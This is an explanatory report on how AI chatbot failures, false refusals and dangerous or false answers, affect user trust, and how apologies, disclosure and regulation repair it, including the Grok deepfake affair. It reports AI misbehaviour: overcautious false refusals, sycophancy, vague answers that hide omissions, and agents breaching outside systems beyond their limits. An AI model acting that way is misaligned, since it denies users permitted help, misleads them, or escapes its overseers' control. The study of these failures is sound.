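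The researchers screened every chatbot reply to make sure it was harmless, so this experiment didn't test dangerous answers. When the chatbot "complied with a malicious request", it might, for example, have correctly explained how vaccines work to someone planning a speech against them. Participants may also not have stayed in their roles. The researchers didn't ask them directly about trust, so the closest measure is their willingness to use the chatbot again.

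### What an immediate rating leaves out

In both experiments, participants rated each reply before it could affect them. A false answer about chicken gets about 3 out of 5 when someone reads it, but might get 1 from someone who became ill after following it. The customer in the sofa example would have been happy with the promised refund until the shop refused to pay it.

Refusals, by contrast, may seem less harmful over time. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers. Participants rated the psychological effect of refusals in various scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term. One user had felt angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him, as if he were losing a friend. He later said,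 "Looking back, ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance."

These are people's guesses about long-term effects, from a small survey, but they are a reason to suspect that immediate ratings exaggerate the lasting damage to trust from a refusal and understate the damage from a bad answer. To compare the two properly, researchers would have to ask people again after they had found out what happened.

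### What people do after a refusal

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment. Kireyev compared refused prompts with very similar prompts that the same model had answered, in two public collections of real conversations, and checked whether the user sent another message. The analysis covered only prompts with some sign of risk.

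In 7 of the 13 samples with enough data, a refusal clearly lowered the chance of the user sending another message, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For the November version, the drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones, which fits the experiments on wording.

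A simple comparison of refused and answered chats would have overstated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts are more likely to stop early whatever the model replies. For one model, Koala-13b, the raw gap in early stopping was 21 points. After Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts, the gap was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who is asking. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the share of users who continued by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky prompts. With GPT-3.5-turbo, users seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate is very uncertain. When their next message contained text, 78% of the time it repeated the refused request or pushed it further, so those users should not be counted as loyal.

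These figures come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and many of the models are old. They also cover only the next message, so a user who quit in irritation may have returned an hour later. Kireyev made no similar comparison for false or harmful answers, so the study doesn't show which kind of failure drives more people away.

### Whether partial compliance misleads users

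Partial compliance did best among the alternatives to a full answer, but that may be because the replies didn't reveal that anything was being withheld. Zheng and colleagues wrote them with the help of GPT-4o, which they told to produce text that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague" and not to mention any limits on the answer.

Participants noticed that partially compliant replies left something out. On a 7-point scale of how far the chatbot had complied, these replies scored 1.3 points below a full answer, while direct refusals scored 4.2 points below. Yet participants rated the partially compliant replies at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. A company that measures transparency by asking users how transparent a reply seemed may therefore end up rewarding replies that conceal what they withhold.

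How much a vague partial answer matters depends on what the user needs. A novelist who gets a vague paragraph about poisons loses little. A parent asking whether a dose of paracetamol is dangerous might read that "the risk depends on weight and dose", assume there is nothing more to know, and wait. A direct refusal would at least show the parent that they had to ask someone else. The partial answer is safer than a refusal only if it includes the helpline number.

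One of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred direct refusals for a similar reason. She said that softer refusals, which change the subject, may feel gentler to newcomers but become "camouflaged" for regular users. With a direct refusal, she said, "You know when it's happening". She didn't enjoy direct refusals either, and the first ones had made her feel ashamed. Her complaint applies only loosely to partial compliance, because changing the subject is different from giving half an answer.

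A product can admit that an answer is incomplete without listing what it left out. Such a list would give a malicious user things to ask for next, which is an argument for not mentioning omissions at all. A more general notice could read, "I've kept this general for safety reasons. A pharmacist can tell you more."

Admitting that an answer is partial might lose some of the goodwill that partial compliance gains. Redirection, which openly declines before offering something else, lowered satisfaction by 2.74 points, nearly twice as much as partial compliance did. Part of that difference may be due to the openness, but redirection also gave people less of what they had asked for. A fair test would compare the same partial answer with and without the admission.

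If the admission reduces trust only slightly, companies have little excuse for leaving it out. Even if it reduces trust a lot, users who later discover the omission may suspect bad faith and start to doubt every earlier answer.

This question has become more pressing as models use partial compliance more. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely used it. When they held back, they mostly gave direct or explained refusals. On biology research prompts, *RefusalBench* (2026) counted 15.8% of newer models' replies as partial compliance and 29.1% as direct refusals. The two studies used different prompts, so their results don't measure a trend precisely. False refusals also persist. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign biology prompts, compared with 51.9% of the borderline ones.

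### Training products on user ratings

Language models are often trained using a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which replies they will like and scores the language model's replies accordingly. If people prefer false answers to refusals, this training can teach the language model to guess.

In Nahar and colleagues' study, the group that saw two explained refusals gave true answers an average score of 3.77, false answers 2.99 and refusals 1.91. A model trained only to maximise these scores would have an incentive never to refuse, because even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 1.08 points more than admitting ignorance.

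One remedy is to check answers separately and subtract points for false ones. Suppose the developer subtracts 3 points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Guessing then earns, on average,

3.77*p* + (2.99 − 3)(1 − *p*).

This is more than 1.91 only if *p* is above about 51%, so the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong and otherwise refuse. A larger penalty would make the model more cautious. The developer has to base the penalty on how much harm a false answer could do. The developer also has to pay someone to find the false answers, because users' ratings don't identify them reliably.

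User ratings are an even worse measure of safety, because a user who wants to hurt someone will give a dangerous answer the highest rating, and the victim can't rate it. OpenAI's safe-completion training addresses this by scoring safety separately from helpfulness.

Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models and GPT-4o as judges. These often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal strategies, and several ranked direct refusal first when the user had a malicious motive. On requests that sounded more harmful, two of the six ranked full compliance first regardless of motive. Training on such scores could therefore produce a model that refuses more bluntly than users like or one that refuses too little, depending on which judge the developer picked.

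The researchers want training to take more account of what users prefer. That makes sense for how a model refuses, since users know best whether a reply insulted them. But their ratings are a poor guide to whether it should refuse, because the experiment's participants liked full answers almost as much when given malicious roles as when given innocent ones.

### Google's image generator

In February 2024, three weeks after Google launched a feature for creating images, including images of people, its Gemini chatbot produced false pictures and false refusals at the same time. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini appeared to refuse to make images of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits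 its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologised on the company's blog in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), writing that the feature had "missed the mark" and that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, which Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes. Google had tried to make Gemini show a wide range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused prompts that weren't offensive.

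The refusals were ordinary false refusals. The historical pictures are harder to classify, because a measure meant to widen the range of people shown made the pictures inaccurate, so a guardrail can evidently create false answers as well as fail to stop them.

The Gemini affair doesn't show which failure damaged trust in Google more, because both occurred in the same product in the same weeks. It does show how quickly debate can move from a company's competence to its motives. Raghavan had to deny that Google intended the refusals: "We did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group." A wrong picture of a Viking could pass for a technical mistake, but once it appeared alongside refusals that seemed to single out one group, some people suspected that it was deliberate.

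### ChatGPT and emotional conversations

The 2025 dispute over ChatGPT began when its safeguards failed in long conversations. OpenAI responded with stricter safeguards, and Altman later conceded that the company's caution had made the product worse for many users.

Interviews by Tang and colleagues, who ran their survey in August 2025, show how a stricter chatbot can feel. One woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when, she said, "suddenly the safety model pops up" to tell her that it couldn't break curses, which she hadn't asked it to do. She found its offer to talk about fiction instead insulting.

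Another user mentioned to a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it told him to see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. He had lost trust in the chatbot's goodwill, but a satisfaction score would record this only as a low number. The mental health workers generally supported referring people to human care, though they recognised that it could feel like abandonment. One warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

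In October 2025, Altman promised to relax most restrictions for adults. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI reserves its stronger protections for groups such as known minors and higher-risk accounts.

This approach should reduce false refusals for most adults if OpenAI identifies the right people. OpenAI found that safety summaries made no meaningful difference to users' preferences, but that finding comes from everyday chats, where ChatGPT rarely needs them, so it doesn't show how the system feels to someone wrongly judged to be at risk.

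## Whether apologies, explanations and disclosure restore trust

After a failure, a chatbot can apologise or explain itself, and the company behind it can disclose what happened and fix the cause. In experiments, apologies and explanations usually restore some of the lost trust but rarely all of it. Researchers have mostly tested them after wrong answers and misunderstandings, so little is known about how well they work after a false refusal or a dangerous answer. It is even less clear whether companies' disclosures restore trust.

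### How much trust comes back

One way to score a repair is by the share of lost trust that returns:

share recovered = (trust after repair − trust after failure) ÷ (trust before failure − trust after failure).

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, measured trust before an error, after it, and after an attempted repair. They asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI "doctor" about fish oil, and showed them advice that conflicted with what they already knew. Participants then read a longer version of the conversation, in which the AI doctor gave a reason for the error and offered either more information or sympathy. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 and then rose to 3.88, recovering about 32% of the loss.

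Some of that trust might have returned without any repair attempt. The experiment couldn't test this because every participant received one.

Robot studies give similar figures. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. After failing, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This recovered 44% of the lost trust when the robot's job was to deliver materials and 38% when it was to gather information. Most of the recovery was in how people rated the robot's communication, while their belief in its competence recovered only partly.

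Two chatbot experiments included a group for which the chatbot made no attempt to repair trust. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), a chatbot either misunderstood the user or failed to understand the request at all. Trust was higher if the chatbot then apologised, showed what had led to its answer, or offered alternatives to choose from. Asking the user for help finding the error made no clear difference. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from an assistant based on a language model. They trusted the assistant more if it told them about its mistakes, and telling them early tended to work better.

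Apologies and explanations may differ more in their effect on behaviour than on stated trust. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* summarises an article by Konopka and Wiesche on a study of 261 people, which may be the same experiment. The two approaches restored stated trust about equally, but people who got explanations were more likely to keep using the chatbot, a difference that a company would have missed if it only surveyed its users.

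### Recovery through correct answers

Trust can also recover because the product starts getting things right. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. Each participant got one of three aids: confidence scores, explanations of what the model could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control.

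Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered logarithmically, quickly at first and more slowly later. The recovery curve was equivalent for all three aids. Every participant had one of them, so the experiment can't show whether any was better than no aid.

Correct answers alone could produce a curve of roughly this shape. Someone keeping a tally would see the model's record fall to 67% after the third question and climb back to 83% by the sixth. The record would not reach 90% until the tenth question, or 95% until the twentieth.

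Participants' trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of each answer's reliability, and some expressed lasting distrust despite the later correct answers. The timing of the error may have contributed, because it came after only two correct answers.

### What goes into an apology

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, reviewed research on apologies by AI systems and drew up a list of 12 components from studies of human apologies. Nine of them can be put into words. In the case of the customer who hired a van to return a sofa, the shop's chatbot might write:

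| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Cue | "I'm sorry." |
| Responsibility | "This was my mistake." |
| Affirmation of the harm | "You paid for a van because I promised you a refund." |
| Explanation | "I didn't check the date of your order." |
| Moral admission | "It was wrong to promise you money without checking." |
| Regret | "I wish I hadn't put you to this trouble." |
| Reform | "I'll check the date first in future." |
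| Repair | "The shop will pay for the van." |
| Petition | "Please forgive the error." |

The other three are listening to the person, showing concern for them, and *demonstration*, which means keeping the promises in the apology.

A chatbot can write all nine sentences in a second, but it may be unable to keep the two promises they contain. Apologising to one customer doesn't retrain the model, so the next customer may get the same bad answer. The chatbot may also have no authority to pay for the van. If so, the apology contains a second unauthorised promise, which is another guardrail failure.

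Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested which kind of apology people prefer. They showed 162 people three scripted conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked solving problems and working in teams. In another, it cited an article that didn't exist, and in the third it seemed to get the time of a booking wrong. After Alice pointed out the problem, participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the better one. There were three types:

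- A *rote* apology was just "I'm sorry."
- An *explanatory* apology added the cause of the error.
- An *empathic* apology added its effect on Alice.

Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, and this preference was clear after the wrong booking time. After the stereotyped career advice, they preferred empathic apologies. After the invented article, explanatory apologies ranked first, but none of the differences was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

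The content of the explanations may account for some of this. The chatbot attributed its career advice to stereotypes in its training data, which some participants took as an excuse. It said it had invented the article because it generates replies from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This is honest, but it also gives Alice a reason to doubt the replacement article that came with the apology. The chatbot attributed the booking error to a missed time difference, which is a specific mistake and easy to correct.

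Rote apologies ranked last in all three conversations, although 61% of those who chose one liked that it was short and direct.

The experiment measured which apology people preferred, so it doesn't show that any of them restored trust. Participants also judged mistakes the chatbot made with a fictional user, and it always corrected them on the first attempt. People might have liked even an apology that explained the error well much less if the chatbot had then invented another article.

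### Who makes the correction

Trust also depends on whether the correction comes from the chatbot that made the mistake. In Sen and Lee (2026), *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected it.

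| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The three corrections changed people's minds about equally well, but participants trusted Drew more if it had corrected itself. Judging by the reported statistics, the comparison covered 102 of the 120 people. The small talk that had made Drew likeable could later look like manipulation. One participant who saw Dr. Kerry's correction decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to hide an intention to lie.

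Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. However, they measured trust only at the end, so trust in Drew may have fallen in all three groups, and fallen least in the group where it corrected itself.

A chatbot that corrects its own error can reach the people who got the wrong answer, many of whom will never see a retraction on a web page. But it can do this only if it detects the error or someone reports it, and if the user is still there to read the correction.

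### When the failure happens again

People use chatbots for months, so they may get several apologies for the same fault. The main evidence on repeated apologies comes from robot studies. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert that tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations over several failures. None fully restored trust, though the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

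In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that failed three times. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures than when it ignored them. Ratings also fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in different ways, perhaps because people could learn what to expect. Users might similarly adapt more easily to a chatbot that consistently makes mistakes with dates than to one that fails unpredictably.

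Promising to improve is the riskiest way to repair trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In another, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than if it had not responded to the first failure. This should worry companies whose chatbots routinely promise to do better, because the promise doesn't change the model.

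Improving a system can restore more trust than anything said about the failure. Sen and Lee cite research in which people's trust rose above its starting level after they saw that a system had improved.

### Trust that the product hasn't earned

The experiments suggest that an apology without a fix can lead users to depend again on a product that is as unreliable as before.

The researchers had planned both Drew's error and its correction. Yet several participants took the correction as evidence that Drew learns from its mistakes, and one said that Drew updates its sources when it is wrong. This inference would be more reasonable in a real product, because a chatbot that catches its own errors has a useful ability that others may lack. But a developer could also fake that ability by scripting a few harmless errors and corrections.

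Chen and colleagues tested an AI doctor that attributed an error either to its own inaccurate information or to the user providing too little. When the doctor appeared in an ordinary ChatGPT window, trust was higher if it took the blame (3.96) than if it blamed the user (3.49). When it looked human, trust was about the same for both explanations (4.01 and 4.06, respectively).

Of the eight versions, the one with the highest trust score, 4.38, had a human-looking AI doctor that blamed the user and offered sympathy. Only 64 people saw that version, so the exact figure is uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI doctors don't always need to take full responsibility. This is fair if the patient did leave out something important. But a company that chose replies only by how much trust they restored might end up with a chatbot that blames patients for its own mistakes while offering sympathy.

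A friendly manner can also protect trust regardless of performance. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) had 132 students make virtual investments over seven rounds, with advice from a "chatbot" that a person secretly operated. The researchers had fixed losses in the fourth and sixth rounds in advance, so the chatbot's manner had no bearing on them. Students kept their investments steadier when the chatbot addressed them as a friend than when it called them "master".

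Some restored trust is deserved, however. Trust can fall too far after a single error, as the lasting distrust in the trivia experiment suggests, and an apology that reverses part of the fall may bring trust closer to what the product's reliability warrants. How much of the fall it should reverse depends on how strongly the apology indicates that something has changed.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that the furniture shop has fixed its chatbot's refund problem. If the chatbot apologises to everyone who complains, whether or not the problem has gone, the apology is no evidence of a fix and the estimate should stay at 30%. Now suppose that 80% of companies that have fixed such a problem publish convincing test results, and that only 10% of those that haven't fixed it manage to do so. If the shop publishes such results, the chance that it has fixed the problem becomes

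(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 77%.

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why proof of a fix should restore more trust than an apology. A company that hasn't fixed the problem would struggle to produce that proof.

Explanations fall somewhere in between. Alice can test the explanation about time differences by making another booking, but she can't check a claim about training data. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* warns that explanations can increase misplaced confidence, depending on how and when users get them.

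### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

Companies can do much more to repair trust than their chatbots can, because they can change or withdraw the model, compensate people and let outsiders check the result. A full repair would include admitting the failure, explaining its cause, fixing it and proving that the fix works.

OpenAI provided most of this in spring 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic* (too eager to please). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a guardrail failure because OpenAI believes the update weakened a training signal that had limited sycophancy.

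The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained the failure publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it admitted that "we fell short" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it, a decision the company described as "the wrong call". OpenAI also admitted that its pre-release checks had not included a test for sycophancy, and promised to add one and to let such problems block future launches.

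The extra detail won over at least one critic. The software developer Willison (2025) had called the first post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. His reaction is only an anecdote, and few ordinary users are likely to read an account of how OpenAI trains its models.

Restoring the old version was an unusually convincing fix because users already knew how it behaved, whereas they would have had to learn how a new model behaved from scratch. The repair was weakest on proof, since neither post gave figures comparing the sycophancy of the withdrawn and restored versions, and users had to take the promises about future launches on faith.

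The announcement may also have reduced some people's trust. Someone who had enjoyed ChatGPT's praise for a business plan would have learned from OpenAI that the praise might be insincere. If that user then trusted ChatGPT less, the drop would correct trust that had been too high. A company that stayed silent to avoid such a drop would be keeping trust it hadn't earned.

### Disclosing what agents did

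OpenAI's disclosures about its AI agents in 2026 were slower, and some came only after outsiders had exposed an incident. In August, OpenAI and two independent firms published reports on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The independent reports meant readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

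In early September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face attack. One of them said OpenAI had refused to answer, Fortune (2026) reported.

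In its defence, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared. It also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and that its own practices "need to expand", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

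The delay was longer in Australia, where the government didn't learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Late disclosure makes trust harder to restore after an incident because users may come to doubt the company's honesty as well as the product's safety. An apology for the agent's behaviour doesn't resolve that doubt, but prompt disclosure of the next incident might.

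Laws can make prompt disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. No American law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents, according to Fortune. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the models it considers riskiest to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when. These reports go to the regulator, so users may still not learn about the incidents.

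Anthropic has reported many incidents in the documents it releases with new models. In 2026 it also disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traced the access to a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the internet, and also judged that the models had behaved recklessly. This admits more than blaming the set-up alone would, but the company was assessing its own models.

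Disclosing incidents can make a company look worse than its rivals. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's model reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only incidents described in enough detail, so the counts reflect how much each company published as well as how its agents behaved, and they should not be read as a safety ranking.

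No published study seems to have measured the same users' trust before and after any of these disclosures. Companies could do this by regularly surveying a fixed group of users, which would give them a baseline before something went wrong. Satisfaction ratings would be a poor substitute, since the users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic model that the company later withdrew.

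## Whether users and investors leave after a failure

In January 2026, while Grok was flooding X with sexualised images of real people, its share of American chatbot users rose. By April, its monthly downloads had fallen by nearly 60%. These changes suggest opposite answers to whether users mind a guardrail failure, so it matters what caused each.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, anyone on X could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), a legal analysis of the affair, reports that the victims included children whom users had Grok undress in photos. Grok's account posted its replies publicly, so any picture it made was also published.

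Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the images that the Grok account posted in 24 hours. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", and that sexualised content made up 85% of the account's images. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. If that means 79 each, Grok produced about 17 times as many as all five together. The real gap may be smaller, because the count for Grok included suggestive pictures and the count for the websites seems to have covered only undressing.

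The count of 6,700 an hour comes from one day, so it can't give a total. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* that Canada's privacy commissioner later spoke of millions of sexualised deepfakes. The two figures are compatible, since Grok would have needed about twelve days at that rate to make two million. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

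Grok had few guardrails to stop any of this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the serious risks of its services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse images on its platform as a "low risk item".

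Two American states are suing Grok's makers, alleging that they deliberately used weak guardrails to attract users to a lagging product, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026). The complaints cite safety instructions to presume good faith, which also stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" don't necessarily refer to a minor.

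If the states are right, xAI never meant to block many of the pictures, so they were not guardrail failures under its own rules. Pictures of abused children are different, since no lawful policy could allow them. The allegation gives people a reason to doubt the company's integrity as well as its ability.

### What xAI changed

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Most users lost access, and the company could, in theory, identify the rest from their card details. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and that the restriction did not change the model itself. The British government called the restriction "insulting" to victims because it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

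By 15 January, X had also announced measures to stop users editing pictures into explicit images. Ofcom, the British media regulator, welcomed the measures but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In February, Reuters found that the measures had stopped Grok's account on X from producing such images, but that the separate Grok chatbot still made them. It did so even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

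In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly, according to a Wired investigation cited in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The next month, xAI sued a 67-year-old male user whom it accused of sexualising images of adults and children (24matins, *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes*, 2026). The lawsuit fits Musk's position that people who make illegal content with Grok should face the consequences, but it doesn't address the complaint that Grok made the content for them.

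### What regulators did

Authorities in Europe, Asia and North America opened investigations, most of them within weeks:

- Canada: The privacy commissioner opened a case on 15 January, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In June he found that both companies had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards (Bryant, *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*). He had recommended that they suspend it until they had safeguards in place (Narcity, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). xAI accepted only some of his recommendations, and he considers that the violation continues (BetaKit, *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*). The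 Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has asked for the power to issue fines and binding orders.
- United Kingdom: Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains no findings yet. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
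- European Union: In January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. Its investigation was still pending on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, including its blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine with the American government's support, as Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.
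- Ireland and Spain: Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February. The Spanish government ordered prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok over AI-generated child abuse images (Chan, *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*, 2026).
- France: Prosecutors raided X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk, who did not appear. In May they opened a judicial investigation, which puts judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). That case also covers alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data.
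- United States: Virginia and Oregon filed their lawsuits in November against X Corp. and SpaceX, Musk's space company, which had bought xAI in February. They also allege that xAI sent incomplete reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children, which left the centre unable to act in 90% of cases. California opened an investigation of its own.

India and Malaysia also began inquiries in January.

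Like xAI's restrictions, the British investigation doesn't cover the separate Grok chatbot. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act treats an AI picture shared on a social network like any other post, but doesn't cover every chatbot that people use in private. So Ofcom could pursue X over what Grok posted there, while the separate chatbot continued to make the images.

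The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones.

These cases came too late to help anyone decide in January whether to keep using Grok. Canada's finding took five months, and Ofcom and the European Commission still have not reached findings after almost eleven months. Users had to judge the company from news reports and from their own use of the chatbot, which mostly worked as they wanted.

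### Grok's audience during and after the scandal

Two sets of figures for Grok's rise are in circulation. Both come from Apptopia, a firm that estimates how many people use mobile apps.

| Grok's share in the United States | January 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Reuters reported it | 1.9% | 14% | 17.8% |
| As Kantrowitz reported it | 1.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |

The two sets of figures probably use different denominators. Reuters' January 2026 figures for ChatGPT (52.9%), Gemini (29.4%) and Grok (17.8%) add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and so do its January 2025 figures, so they seem to be shares of those three apps alone. Kantrowitz describes his figures, which show Grok rising from 12.0% to 15.2%, as shares of all daily users of chatbot apps, so they are the better measure of Grok's market share. Both sets show Grok's share growing by about a quarter in one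 month.

Kantrowitz reports that daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January, just as news of the images broke.

Grok's downloads then fell by nearly 60%, from over 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, according to figures from AppMagic, another analytics firm, cited in Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026). April's total is about 277,000 a day, well below the rate before the scandal. If the two firms count downloads in the same way, the fall was larger than January's increase.

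Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) has American data for the following months. Grok's downloads did not rise in any month from February to July, and its daily users did not rise from March to July. Both rose in August, downloads by 16.6% and daily users by 1.9%.

None of these figures measures how many people left. Market share reflects both arrivals and departures, so new users can hide the loss of existing ones. If an app starts the month with 100 users, loses 20 disgusted users and gains 50 curious ones, it has grown by 30% even though a fifth of its original users quit. Meta AI became the second-largest chatbot app in the United States in August even though its churn rate, the rate at which users leave, was 53%.

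The data also cover mobile apps, so they probably miss many people who used Grok only inside X, where the scandal took place.

### Why downloads rose and then fell

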